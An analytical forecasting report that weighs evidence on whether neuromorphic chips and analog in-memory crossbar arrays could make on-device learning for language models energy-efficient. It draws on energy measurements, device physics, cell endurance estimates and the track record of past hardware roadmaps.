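The last row shows Verma's measurement of Qwen3-8B. A busy H100 generates a token with a quarter of the energy Abreu and colleagues estimate for Loihi 2, while running a model more than 20 times as large. The 370-million-weight model on Loihi 2 is also weak for its size. It averaged 39.6 per cent on six language tests, while Qwen2-500M, one of the models in the energy comparison, averaged 51.1. When reading long prompts, an H100 running the 370-million-weight model used as little as 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 on Loihi 2. Abreu and colleagues designed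 the system for devices that serve one person, and a twofold saving is respectable for that purpose.

Other claims rest on weaker evidence. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a report of up to ten times less energy on a multi-chip Loihi 2 system, again compared with an edge GPU. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) estimates energy use by counting spikes, and its conclusion states that system-level energy claims require running the model on physical neuromorphic hardware. Fewer spikes should mean less energy, but a spike count doesn't include idle power, memory reads or the host computer.

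### A checklist for the next claim

A forecaster can apply these checks, in order, to a new announcement. The first two rule out most announcements, at least as evidence on the new-hardware question.

1. **Learning or inference.** Find the sentence that describes how the weights change. If they came from a GPU and stay fixed, the result may matter for the price of inference, but it has no direct bearing on learning.
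2. **How many weights learn.** Count only the connections that change on the chip, and leave out frozen layers. Below about a billion, the result is mainly evidence about sensors and robots.
3. **What the rule does on the chip.** Look for a section on hardware limitations or deployment. A rule that adapts weights repeatedly in simulation may write each of them only once in silicon.
4. **The same method on ordinary hardware.** Look for a comparison that runs one algorithm on both machines, and check the CPU as well as the GPU. If the headline uses a different baseline, use the smaller ratio.
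5. **Equal accuracy.** Compare systems that reach the same score, and check that the energy figure comes from a network of the size that reached it. A chip with a lower score may be doing an easier job.
6. **A busy competitor.** Find the GPU's batch size. A result against one example at a time says little about a data centre.
7. **The whole system.** Look for total energy measured at the board, including idle power, conventional processors, memory and the host. If the paper gives only dynamic energy, expect the ratio to shrink.
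8. **The share of the job.** Put the learning step's share of total energy into the formula for the overall saving. A step that uses 5 per cent of the energy can't save more than 5 per cent.
9. **Measured or estimated.** Give full weight only to a meter reading from the complete network. Discount a figure scaled up from one block, and discount a spike count further.

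## Judging analog hardware that trains in place

Analog in-memory computing multiplies by a weight inside the memory cell that stores it, whereas a neuromorphic chip has to move the weight a short distance to a separate circuit. In principle, the analog cell can also update its weight in place, which would suit online learning better than any of the other three routes. So far, though, analog cells have mostly done the work that training shares with inference, while digital processors still tend to handle the learning step.

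### A grid of resistors

A crossbar array is a grid of wires with a tiny adjustable resistor wherever a row crosses a column. Each resistor stores a weight as its conductance, or how easily current flows through it. To multiply, the chip puts a voltage on each row to represent one input number. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals its conductance times the voltage. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents entering a column add up, and their total is one output of the matrix multiplication.

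Suppose the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and the two resistors on the first column have conductances of 2 and 4 microsiemens. The column carries 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.0 microamps. All the columns compute their sums at the same time, so a 512-by-512 array does about 262,000 multiplications in one read. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024) assume in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* that a read takes about 40 nanoseconds. A conductance can't be negative, so chips usually store a weight as the difference between the conductances of two resistors.

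The same array can do the backward pass. The chip puts the error signals on the columns as voltages and reads the currents on the rows, which gives the Wᵀδ that backpropagation needs. Some local learning rules exist largely to avoid using the weights in both directions, but a crossbar can do this from a single copy of the weights.

The grid can also update the weights. Because a weight's gradient is its input times its output error, the chip sends short voltage pulses along the rows in proportion to the inputs and along the columns in proportion to the errors. A resistor changes by a small step only when pulses on its row and column coincide, so all the resistors change at once, each roughly in proportion to its input times its error. Gokmen and Vlasov proposed this at IBM in 2016 and projected very large gains from it. Rasch and colleagues estimate that one parallel update of a 512-by-512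 array takes 31 nanoseconds, compared with about 3,000 if a digital processor calculates and adds up the gradients.

### Faults that matter more in training

The resistors are made of materials that are awkward to work with. In resistive memory (ReRAM), a conducting filament grows or shrinks inside a thin film. In phase-change memory, heat switches an alloy between a crystal and a glass. In electrochemical memory (ECRAM), moving ions change the conductance.

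With many of these materials, upward and downward pulses have unequal effects. A common model gives a cell a range from −1 to 1, with upward steps that shrink as it approaches 1 and downward steps that shrink as it approaches −1. If an upward pulse adds 0.05 × (1 − w) and a downward pulse subtracts 0.05 × (1 + w), then at w = 0.5 the steps are 0.025 up and 0.075 down. One pulse each way should leave the weight unchanged, but it falls by about 0.05. Training produces many pulses that should cancel, because different examples pull a weight in different directions. Each cell therefore drifts towards the point where its up and down steps are equal, regardless of the training data, and that point varies from cell to cell.

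The steps can also be very coarse. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.8 distinguishable levels per cell across 25 ReRAM cells. An update much smaller than a step either has no effect or changes the cell by a whole step.

Converters, which turn digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into digital numbers, add a third source of error. A converter with few levels cuts off large values and loses the differences between small ones. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, simulated a two-layer language model with output converters of different precision. The final loss was 2.33 with eight bits in both directions and 3.53 with four bits.

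These faults also affect inference, but there the weights are fixed, so an engineer can set each cell carefully, check it and tune the rest of the system around the remaining errors. In training, the weights and activations keep changing, and a bad update changes the inputs to the next one. *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* (Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2020) reports that applying updates directly to simulated phase-change cells gave 83 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.3 per cent for ordinary training of the same small network.

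### Why summing gradients needs precision

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two examples in a batch, one that pushes a weight by +10.0 and another by −9.9, for a true sum of 0.1. If the hardware rounds each push to the nearest whole number, the sum is 10 − 10 = 0 and the weight doesn't change. If it records the first push just 1 per cent too high, the sum is 0.2, double the true value. Each push is about a hundred times larger than the sum, so a percentage error in either one becomes roughly a hundred times larger in the result.

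Real gradients also cancel heavily, though usually less than this. When Wu and colleagues trained a small digital model with eight-bit weights or eight-bit activations, the final loss hardly changed, but eight-bit gradients badly damaged training. An analog cell with a few hundred uneven steps is poorly suited to storing a sum of gradients that largely cancel.

Some researchers keep the sum in analog cells anyway and correct for the errors. A family of methods called Tiki-Taka uses one array to collect gradients and another to hold the weights, and a digital filter passes on only the changes that persist. Newer versions also flip the sign of the incoming gradient at intervals to cancel each cell's offset. If a cell reads 0.3 too high and the true gradient is 0.1, it reads 0.4 with the normal sign and 0.2 with the sign flipped. The difference is 0.2, which is twice the gradient.

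Rasch and colleagues estimate that the most advanced version, AGAD, takes 62 nanoseconds per update. In their simulations, it trained networks of up to 235,000 weights to about the same accuracy as ordinary training. Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning*, simulated a related method on a task closer to an individual update. They copied a finished vision model with 26.6 million weights into simulated ReRAM cells and trained it further to tell apart two or five new kinds of picture, a very modest task for a model of that size. The analog version ended up about 2 per cent behind the digital one, and the gap grew with the harder task.

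### Keeping the gradients digital

Wu and colleagues took the other approach and went much further in scale. In their design, the arrays do the forward and backward matrix multiplications. A digital processor calculates the gradients, runs the optimizer and decides how much each weight should change. Most of those changes are smaller than a cell's smallest step, so the processor saves them in a residual buffer, H, until they add up to at least one pulse. If q is the weight change that one pulse should make and ΔW is the change the optimizer wants, then at every step the processor

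1. adds ΔW to H,
2. divides H by q and rounds towards zero to get n, the number of pulses to send,
3. subtracts n × q from H.

With q = 0.002 and three successive changes of 0.0007, the buffer reaches 0.0007, then 0.0014, then 0.0021. Only the third step sends a pulse, which leaves 0.0001 in the buffer. The chip doesn't check whether the cell moved by the right amount, but the next forward pass uses the actual weights, so later gradients can counteract some of the errors.

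Nandakumar and colleagues used a buffer of this kind in 2020, with a simpler optimizer. On Wu and colleagues' language models, that method ended with a loss of about 10.8, the same as guessing at random among 50,257 tokens. Wu and colleagues lowered the loss by switching to the Adam optimizer, rescaling signals to fill the converters' range, and spreading the starting weights across each cell's range regardless of layer width.

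With these changes, they trained five transformers of 6.8 to 123.6 million weights from scratch on web text, using about 20 tokens per weight. The loss scaled as the number of weights to the power −0.231, compared with −0.238 for ordinary digital training. Making a model ten times larger would therefore cut the loss by 41 per cent in analog and 42 per cent in digital. This is the best evidence so far that analog faults don't accumulate and prevent learning as models grow.

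The analog models were worse at every size, though. With 30 million weights, the analog model had a loss of 4.87 and the digital one 4.55. Based on the analog trend, an analog model would need about a third more weights to match the digital one. Since the training text grows with the model, that means about 1.8 times the compute. An energy comparison at equal quality would have to include this increase. All of these models are also weak. A loss of 4.87 means a perplexity of 130, and a commercial model starts from a far lower perplexity.

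Wu and colleagues simulated the whole experiment. They fitted the simulated cells to measurements of real lithium-ion ECRAM, but a fitted model leaves out whatever the measurements missed, and they ran each condition only once. The choice of material also matters. In a smaller test with eight-layer models, simulated lithium ECRAM reached a loss of 1.86, against 1.84 for digital training. Simulated phase-change memory reached only 2.79, though phase-change memory has a much more extensive record in working chips.

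### How much of the energy saving survives

Wu and colleagues didn't model energy use, but they warn that their 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters could use a lot of energy. Nandakumar and colleagues estimated the energy use of this type of design from circuits they had drawn up but not built. They compared it with two purely digital designs for training a network of 198,760 weights on one image of a handwritten digit.

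| Design | Forward and backward passes (nanojoules) | Weight update (nanojoules) | Total (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, 32-bit | 5,710 | 8,640 | 14,350 |
| Digital, 4-bit weights | 1,800 | 76 | 1,870 |
| Analog arrays, digital gradients | 21 | 62 | 83 |

The analog design uses 22 times less energy than the better digital design. The headline figure from this table, a 172-fold saving, came from comparing it with the weaker one. The digital update accounts for three-quarters of the energy the analog design uses.

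That update uses so little energy only because Nandakumar and colleagues rounded the activations and errors to three bits before multiplying them. The rounding left fewer than 1 per cent of the weight changes nonzero, and the processor skipped the rest. If the analog design had to do the 32-bit design's full update, it would use about 8,660 nanojoules and the saving would shrink from 172-fold to 1.7-fold. Three bits were enough for handwritten digits but probably wouldn't be enough for a language model, given how badly eight-bit gradients did in Wu and colleagues' test.

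Counting operations leads to a similar limit. Training on a token takes 6N operations, 2N of which compute the gradients. If analog arrays did the other 4N without using any energy and an ordinary accelerator computed the gradients, the energy used for arithmetic would fall threefold, far short of the tenfold saving required by the new-hardware question. The design also saves little memory, because it still keeps four numbers per weight in digital memory, as ordinary training with Adam does, with the residual in place of the weight.

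Adapters could change this calculation, because the model's frozen weights need only forward and backward passes, which a crossbar does well. If the adapter has a hundredth as many weights as the model, its own training takes about 0.06N operations, against 4N for the passes through the frozen weights. Nearly all of the arithmetic could then run on the arrays. The adapter's weights would sit in ordinary digital memory, however, so a forecaster has to decide in advance whether such a chip would count as learning on analog hardware. By the strict wording of the new-hardware question, it would not.

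Crossbars also don't suit every part of a language model. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta point out in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) that the part of attention that compares tokens doesn't map naturally onto an array of fixed weights, and that converters and the remaining digital work can cancel out the savings of a whole system.

Tasnim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging ECRAM for Edge Continual Learning*, simulated continual learning on a processor with ECRAM arrays attached, using the measured behaviour of cells they had made. A network with about 100,000 weights learned handwritten digits while replaying stored examples. The simulated system used 112 times less energy than an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU, but got 84.2 per cent of the digits right compared with the GPU's 90.9. The researchers note that the GPU spent most of its time launching tiny jobs, a weakness that also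 made Loihi 2 look better. They also found that the choice of memory cell made little difference to speed, because the ordinary processor that calculated the gradients was the bottleneck.

Summing gradients in analog cells would avoid most of this digital work. But Lee and colleagues expect digital operations to dominate the energy use of AGAD too, because it keeps a running average for every cell.

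### How many writes a cell survives

Each pulse wears a cell slightly, and materials differ enormously in how many pulses they survive. *Pr1–xCaxMnO3-Based Memristive Heterostructures*, a review of resistive memory, reports endurance of 10,000 to 100,000 cycles for flash memory and about a million for commercial ReRAM. Some laboratories have claimed up to 10¹⁵ cycles for single ReRAM cells, but a product needs nearly all of its cells to last. At the low end, *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* shows a hafnium-oxide cell failing after about 26,000 cycles.

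Suppose an agent learns from 100,000 tokens a day in ten passes, so that each weight gets a million training examples a day. In Rasch and colleagues' simulations of a small image network, the busiest cells in the gradient array received 0.5 to 4 pulses per example, while the busiest weight cells received only 2 to 4 per 10,000 examples. The table uses one pulse per example for the gradient cells and three per 10,000 for the weight cells. For digital gradients, it assumes ten updates a day with at most one pulse each.

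| Cells | Writes per day | Life at 26,000 writes | Life at 1 million writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient array | 1,000,000 | 37 minutes | 1 day |
| Weight array fed by a gradient array | 300 | 3 months | 9 years |
| Weight array with digital gradients | 10 | 7 years | 270 years |

These lifetimes are rough estimates. The endurance figures count full switches between high and low resistance, and the small pulses used in training probably do less damage. A language model's gradients may also produce a different number of pulses. But even if the estimates are a hundred times too low, a gradient array made of ordinary ReRAM would last only about a hundred days, which is too short for a data centre.

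*Electrochemical ohmic memristors for continual learning* calculates endurance differently, counting one write per training batch. At around 12,000 updates per task, cells that survive a million cycles would last for about 83 tasks. That may be enough for a sensor that learns something new every few weeks, but an agent that learned a task every day would wear out its cells in under three months.

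So digital gradients protect the cells but give up much of the energy saving, while analog gradients save more energy but wear the cells. Rasch and colleagues suggest using different memory for the gradients and the weights. The gradient array has to hold its contents for only 100 to 1,000 examples, so engineers could build it from capacitors, or from a material that loses its contents quickly but withstands many writes, and use a material with longer retention for the weights. The chip would then have two kinds of analog memory, both of which have to work.

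### What physical chips have trained

As far as the published record shows, no analog chip had trained a sizeable model by late 2026. Wu and colleagues compiled on-chip training studies in which analog cells held all of a network's matrix weights. The largest network they list that ran on physical hardware dates from 2018 and had 205,000 weights. The second largest, by Nandakumar and colleagues, had 198,760 weights and reached 97.7 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits. In the main experiment, though, the cells only stored the weights and received the pulses that updated them, while a computer read the weights out and did the multiplications. The largest equilibrium network in the list, a type that learns by settling into a stable state, had 8,200 weights.

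The largest simulated network in the list grew from 34 million weights in 2020 to 123.5 million in 2026, while the record for physical hardware still dates from 2018. Lee and colleagues' demonstration of AGAD, published in September 2026, used two-by-two arrays of cells to copy a target weight of −0.5 into the cells along one diagonal. It showed that the method works on real, imperfect cells. Scaling up to a language model means solving problems that a four-cell array doesn't have, such as voltage loss along long wires and keeping thousands of converters matched.

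The list leaves out experiments that kept some layers digital, so somebody may have trained a larger network partly on analog cells. The gap would still be very large, because a trillion-weight model is about five million times the size of the 2018 network.

### Analog inference is moving faster

Chips that only run models have done much better. In November 2026, *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) described a chip from IBM and Micron that bonds a logic chip to a wafer of flash memory and stores 24 million weights. With the chip doing its matrix multiplications, an image network with 11 million weights scored 95.96 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 96.39 in software. On the harder CIFAR-100, it scored 3.2 points lower than in software. The chip fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimetre, about 70 times as many as IBM's earlier phase-change chip. At that density,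 an 8-billion-weight model would need about 17 square centimetres of silicon, and a trillion-weight model about a fifth of a square metre.

*Update Disturbance-Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Deep Learning Accelerators* cites an expectation that advanced analog inference chips will be 140 times as energy-efficient as digital systems. Narayanan and colleagues measured 4.2 trillion operations per joule on an analog chip, at a precision equivalent to three-bit weights. Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 20 trillion four-bit operations per joule, so the analog chip has no advantage in arithmetic alone. Like Loihi 2, it saves energy mainly by never fetching weights from main memory, so the gain could be small in a data centre that runs full batches.

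Analog arrays therefore suit private weights in one respect, since a private copy would avoid the penalty of fetching its weights for a single user. But every customer would need their own chips, and those chips are hard to train. Changing a weight in flash requires erasing a whole block and then reprogramming it cell by cell. Flash, the densest analog memory, is thus among the least suitable for learning in place, and it belongs with the fixed-weight hardware that Wright and colleagues propose.

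An analog chip that tolerates ten thousand erasures could still be rewritten once a day for 27 years, so a provider could train on ordinary accelerators and load new weights onto the analog chips every night. This would be compatible with daily shared updates but would not settle the new-hardware question.

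## Using past hardware forecasts and current roadmaps

For decades, chip designers have predicted when new hardware would arrive, and a forecaster can check how often they were right. This record matters most for the new-hardware question, because no analog or neuromorphic chip has trained a model close to the size of a commercial language model, so there is no trend to extend. Forecasts about improving a technology already in mass production have mostly come true, while forecasts about bringing a new kind of device to market have mostly failed or come true years late.

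### Clock speeds, transistors and ultraviolet light

*Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) predicted that the leading processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and a clock speed, the number of steps its circuits take each second, of 20 to 30 gigahertz. Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002) reported that Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief technology officer, had told a trade show that the typical desktop computer of 2010 would run at 30 gigahertz. Intel's top desktop processor of 2010 had about 1.2 billion transistors, close to his forecast, but it ran at 3.3 gigahertz, a sixth to a ninth of the speed he predicted.

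He had decent grounds for the forecast. Clock speeds had risen 50-fold in a decade, and Intel's 1989 forecast for the year 2000, a little over 250 megahertz, had proved far too low. The rest of the industry also forecast too much growth. Its 2001 roadmap, reproduced in part in Kahng (2002), projected that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007. By 2013 the roadmap's committees had cut their assumed growth in clock speed to 4 per cent a year.

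Gelsinger's own paper contained the reason its headline forecast missed. He calculated that processors would draw impossible amounts of power if the trends continued, and suggested putting several processors on one chip instead. Chip makers did that, and computers kept getting faster, though not in the way the headline forecast described. Someone forecasting online learning could make the same mistake by predicting a particular kind of chip when the evidence supports only a prediction that online learning will become energy-efficient.

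Forecasts of transistor size were much more accurate. Semiconductor Digest reported that the 1999 roadmap had scheduled 130-nanometre features for 2002 and that the industry reached that size a year early. The 2001 edition scheduled 22 nanometres for 2016, and memory makers were producing chips at about 20 nanometres by the mid-2010s.

Those schedules depended on new ways of printing patterns onto silicon. Design And Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* describes a plan to move to light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres and then to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) or electron beams. The roadmap scheduled the second move for between 2013 and 2016, allowing for what looks like a misplaced decimal point in the article. Chip makers never adopted the 157-nanometre light. Samsung and TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2018 and 2019, and Intel's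 first EUV process was still in pre-production in 2021, according to AnandTech's *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip*. EUV therefore arrived two to six years late, but the industry now relies on it.

### Two new kinds of memory

The closest precedents for analog learning hardware are two memory technologies built from the same kinds of material. One was HP's memristor, a resistive memory cell like the ReRAM in many analog arrays. In 2010 HP signed an agreement with the Korean memory maker Hynix to develop it. eWeek's *HP, Hynix to Collaborate on Memristor Memory Technology* reports HP's claims that the technology would have 100 times the speed of flash memory and use a tenth of the energy.

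HP's target dates for memristor products kept slipping. In 2010 Stan Williams, who led the work, hoped for consumer products by 2013. In October 2011 he expected a rival to flash within a year and a half, and a rival to DRAM, the main working memory of computers, "certainly by 2015", according to Spy Hunter's *HP To Introduce Flash Memory Replacement In 2013*. Scientific American's *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon* gives the 2014 timetable, with early production in 2015, memory modules in 2016 and the Machine, a new kind of computer, in products by 2019. In 2015 HP decided to build the Machine with ordinary DRAM instead of memristors. "We way over-associated this with the memristor," its technology chief said, according to Engadget (2015).

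The original forecasts are worth finding because later accounts can change them. Engadget reported in 2010 that Williams had stressed several times that 2013 was a goal and not a commitment. Four years later, Scientific American omitted that caveat and changed the date, writing that HP had predicted a launch in 2014.

The delay was partly physical and partly commercial. When HP's successor company showed a prototype of the Machine in 2017, nobody had worked out how to make large numbers of reliable memristors, according to Scientific American's *HPE Debuts Its Next-Gen Computer*. The Register (2016) reports that Hynix spent most of its investment budget on DRAM and flash, the products that memristors would have competed with. Resistive memory did reach the market elsewhere, in small amounts inside microcontrollers that Panasonic began making in 2013.

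3D XPoint got much further. Intel (2015) announced it with Micron, claiming that it was already in production and had up to 1,000 times the speed and endurance of flash. eWeek reported that chips would be available in 2016. The first products, sold by Intel as Optane, went on sale in 2017, about a year late, and responded about ten times as fast as flash drives, far short of the claimed speed.

Intel and Micron, two of the world's largest chip makers, mass-produced and sold working 3D XPoint memory, but high manufacturing costs kept it from competing with flash and DRAM. Micron gave up in 2021 after releasing only one real product, according to Tallis (2021) in *Micron Abandons 3D XPoint Memory Technology*. Intel wound down Optane, its line of 3D XPoint products, in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory. Gwennap estimates in *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane* that Intel had already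 lost about $7 billion on the business.

### IBM's analog training chips

Gokmen and Vlasov (2016) made analog training famous with *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*. They projected that one chip could train a network of about a billion weights 30,000 times faster than processors of the time, at up to 84 trillion operations per joule. They gave no date, and the cells their design needed did not exist. They calculated from the circuit design that each cell would need at least 600 distinct levels, with upward and downward steps that matched to within 5 per cent. They tested the idea by simulating a small network that read handwritten digits.

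Ten years later, Lee and colleagues measured an average of 8.8 distinguishable levels in their ReRAM cells, and the largest network known to have been trained on physical analog cells has 205,000 weights. The shortfall in levels shows how far real devices can be from a specification, but it doesn't rule out analog training, because newer methods tolerate much worse cells than the 2016 design did.

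*Crystal Ball Gazing* (Russell, 2019) quotes Dario Gil, then the head of IBM Research, describing a roadmap for "the next eight years or so" that led from digital chips to mixed analog and digital ones, and perhaps to entirely analog cores for training. Gil expected an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. Burns (2021), also from IBM, gave the same rate in slides for energy efficiency up to 2025, and wrote that analog cores "could potentially offer another 100x".

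The digital part of this forecast has gone fairly well across the industry. Nvidia's V100, the leading accelerator when Gil spoke, did about 0.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and the B200 of 2024 does 20 trillion four-bit ones. That is a gain of about 48-fold in five years, compared with the 98-fold that 2.5 times a year would have given. The analog part has about a year left and has produced no results in training. IBM Research reports at least one new digital core a year but says it is exploring analog computation, and the chip IBM built with Micron in 2026 runs models with fixed weights.

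Ordinary chips have also greatly reduced the advantage expected of analog training. In 2016, the projected 84 trillion operations per joule was roughly 10,000 times better than the best processors. It is now about 60 times better than an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic and about four times better than a B200 doing four-bit arithmetic. IBM Research's *The future of AI needs better compute* gives a later estimate of 28 trillion for analog training, not much more than the B200 already achieves with four-bit arithmetic.

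### TrueNorth and Loihi

Neuromorphic projects have mostly avoided giving dates. IBM Research's *IBM's first cognitive computing chips mimic functions of the brain* (2011) gives the long-term goal of SyNAPSE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, as a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt and fit in two litres. The 16-chip TrueNorth system that IBM showed in 2014 had 4 billion synapses, and Intel's Hala Point had 128 billion in 2024, which is growth of about 41 per cent a year. The goal is still about 780 times Hala Point's synapse count, and at the same rate a system would reach it around 2043. This is only a rough estimate because it is based on two machines from different companies. Hala Point also draws up to 2.6 times the power specified in the goal.

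IBM dropped on-chip learning as it moved to larger chips. One of its two prototype cores in 2011 had 65,536 synapses that could learn. TrueNorth, the larger chip that followed, had only programmable synapses, so engineers trained networks on other machines and loaded the weights. IBM's analog programme has since turned towards inference too, which suggests that commercial pressure may not favour chips that learn.

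Intel kept on-chip learning in its Loihi chips and continued to call them research chips. In one demonstration, the first Loihi learned new objects for a robot, with all the learning in a single layer. Intel says this used up to 175 times less energy than a conventional processor. When Intel released Loihi 2 in 2021, it described a path to commercial use but gave no dates, and when it announced Hala Point, it promised commercial products "over the coming years". According to Peddie, Intel's chief executive wants 10 to 15 years for a new architecture, which would end between 2036 and 2041 if counted from 2026.

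### Turning the record into a base rate

The table sorts the dated forecasts by whether they concern an established technology or a new one.

| Forecast | Technology | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989: processor above 250 megahertz | Established | 2000 | Easily beaten |
| Industry, 1999: 130-nanometre features | Established | 2002 | A year early |
| Intel, 2001: a billion transistors | Established | 2010 | On time |
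| Industry, 2001: 22-nanometre features | Established | 2016 | About on time |
| Intel, 2001: 20–30 gigahertz | Established | 2010 | About 3.3 gigahertz |
| IBM, 2019: 2.5 times better efficiency a year | Established | Yearly to 2025 | About half the gain after five years |
| Industry, 2001: EUV or electron beams | New | 2013–2016 | EUV in 2018–2019 |
| HP, 2010: memristors in consumer products | New | 2013 | HP never shipped them |
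| Intel and Micron, 2015: 3D XPoint chips | New | 2016 | 2017, abandoned by 2022 |
| IBM, 2019: analog cores for training | New | About 2027 | None by December 2026 |

Four of the six forecasts about established technologies held. None of the four about new technologies did, if the IBM one counts as a miss a year early. Four cases are too few to justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a new device perhaps a one-in-six chance, (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), of meeting its developers' date. The chance that it arrives eventually is much higher, since EUV and 3D XPoint both did.

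These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they could bias the estimate in either direction. Famous failures are easy to remember, but many projects fail so quietly that nobody records their forecasts. The true rate for new devices could easily be one in three or one in twenty, but the difference between new and established technologies is large enough to remain at either rate.

### From a working device to volume production

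A forecaster can also ignore what developers promise and measure how long earlier technologies took.

| Technology | First working device | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D flash memory (cells stacked in layers) | 2007 | 2013 | 6 |
| FinFET (a transistor with a raised channel) | 1998 | 2011 | 13 |
| EUV, from the first full-size machines | 2006 | 2018–2019 | 12–13 |
| HP's memristor | 2008 | Not by 2026 | 18 or more |

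EUV took more than 30 years, counting from the first laboratory images in the 1980s. When Intel announced 3D XPoint, it mentioned over a decade of research and development, which fits the middle of the table. 3D flash was quick partly because manufacturers already had the customers and factories, and knew how flash cells behaved. Analog and neuromorphic learning has none of these advantages, so 12 to 13 years is a better guide than six. The table includes memristors because averaging only the technologies that succeeded would make the wait look too short.

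The forecast depends on the starting date. Loihi appeared in 2017 and the largest physical analog training run dates from 2018, so a 13-year lag puts volume production around 2030. That is too optimistic, because those devices handled far smaller tasks than frontier AI requires. A better starting point would be the first chip, or group of chips, that trains a language model with a billion weights, and nobody has built one. If one were built in 2030, the same lag would put volume production around 2043.

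The new-hardware question comes close to requiring volume production. Hala Point fits 128 billion synapses on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, so a trillion weights would need about 9,000 of them, more than any laboratory makes by hand. The number would be higher if every weight had to learn.

The device will also have to beat the accelerators on sale when it arrives. If ordinary accelerators become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, they will be 29 times more efficient in ten years. A design that takes ten years to reach the market, and doesn't improve on the way, would therefore need a 290-fold advantage over today's accelerators to have a tenfold advantage at launch. If accelerators improve by 26 per cent a year, it would need about a 100-fold advantage today. Loihi 2's best like-for-like result, 70 times less energy than a mostly idle Jetson board, is below both thresholds. A neuromorphic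 chip made of ordinary transistors would gain something from each new manufacturing process, so the required advantage is a little lower.

### What today's roadmaps commit anyone to

The phrase "not a commitment" was accurate when HP used it, and it applies to most current roadmaps for learning hardware. An engineering commitment has a date, a numerical target that others can measure, and money the company loses if it fails. Google's TPU 8t met that standard years before anyone could use the chip, but the statements below are weaker.

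| Who | Aim | Due | Does it concern learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2019 | Analog cores for training | About 2027 | Yes |
| IBM, 2019 | 1,000 times better AI efficiency | 2029 | Partly |
| EnCharge, 2025 | Extend analog computing to training | Within ten years | Yes |
| *AI+HW 2035*, 2026 | 1,000 times better efficiency in training and inference | About 2035 | Yes, on any hardware |
| Intel, 2024 | Commercial neuromorphic products | "Over the coming years" | Not specifically |
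| Intel's chief executive, 2026 | A new architecture, possibly neuromorphic | 2036–2041 | Not specifically |

Only two of these could be proved wrong before 2030, and both come from IBM. The 1,000-fold target in IBM Research's *IBM Launches Research Collaboration Center to Drive Next-Generation AI Hardware* requires efficiency to double every year for ten years. At the 81 per cent annual growth in Dally's figures, efficiency would rise only about 380-fold in that time.

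One set of slides from EnCharge, a start-up that makes analog chips, shows the difference between a commitment and an aspiration. *The 1000X Play for 2035?* (Gopalakrishnan, 2025), a talk by the company's technology chief at a US National Science Foundation workshop, reports a demonstrated 150 trillion eight-bit operations per joule for the arithmetic alone, on a chip aimed at inference in PCs and robots. The talk lists training among topics for the next ten years, with no product or performance figure.

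EnCharge's approach may suit learning better than resistive arrays. It adds up charge on metal capacitors and loads new weights as needed, so it has no resistors to wear out or drift during training. But moving the weights in and out uses energy, and avoiding that movement was the main reason for computing inside the memory.

Companies that sell neuromorphic products are also moving towards running models. BrainChip's October 2026 product page, *Sequora IP*, advertises a processor design for on-device generative AI.

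Forecasters should also set aside statements about what the industry needs. *Pat Gelsinger warns AI compute efficiency must jump 10,000x* (Chen, 2026) reports one such statement from Gelsinger, who also made the 30-gigahertz forecast. At 40 per cent a year, a 10,000-fold gain would take 27 years. His warning explains why investors fund new hardware, but it contains no estimate of when that hardware will work.

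### Whether AI will shorten the lags

All of these lags come from a time when people did the design work. AI systems can now help design chip layouts, search for learning rules and propose materials, so one could reasonably object that a 13-year lag from the 2000s is weak evidence about lags in the 2030s.

How much this matters depends on how the time was spent. Suppose a 13-year lag consists of four years of algorithm and circuit design, five years of finding materials and running test wafers, and four years of building factories and proving that the product lasts. These figures are invented, but any similar split gives a similar result. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the second twice as fast and the third no faster, the lag falls to 0.4 + 2.5 + 4 = 6.9 years, roughly half. Speeding up design further would save only a few months.

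Slow design was rarely the main problem in these cases. HP couldn't make its cells reliable in large numbers, 3D XPoint cost too much, and the lack of a bright enough light source delayed EUV for years. Intel says EUV simplified the layout rules and allowed rapid development of Loihi 2, but five years later researchers were still using the chip as an experimental platform.

The objection is stronger for neuromorphic chips than for analog ones. Neuromorphic chips use ordinary transistors that factories already make, and much of what holds them back is software and learning rules. Software limits kept Hajizada and colleagues' full learning rule off the chip, and AI programmers could solve that kind of problem in weeks. A learning rule that worked at scale would be harder to find, but the search can be done on computers without waiting for a factory. For analog cells, AI can suggest a new material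 in an afternoon, but somebody still has to deposit it on wafers and pulse it millions of times.

More investment could also shorten the lags. Hynix underinvested in memristors in the early 2010s, whereas memory makers today have customers willing to pay a great deal for technology that makes AI cheaper to run. But those customers are also buying every ordinary accelerator they can get, so a manufacturer short of factory space has little reason to give any of it to an unproven device.

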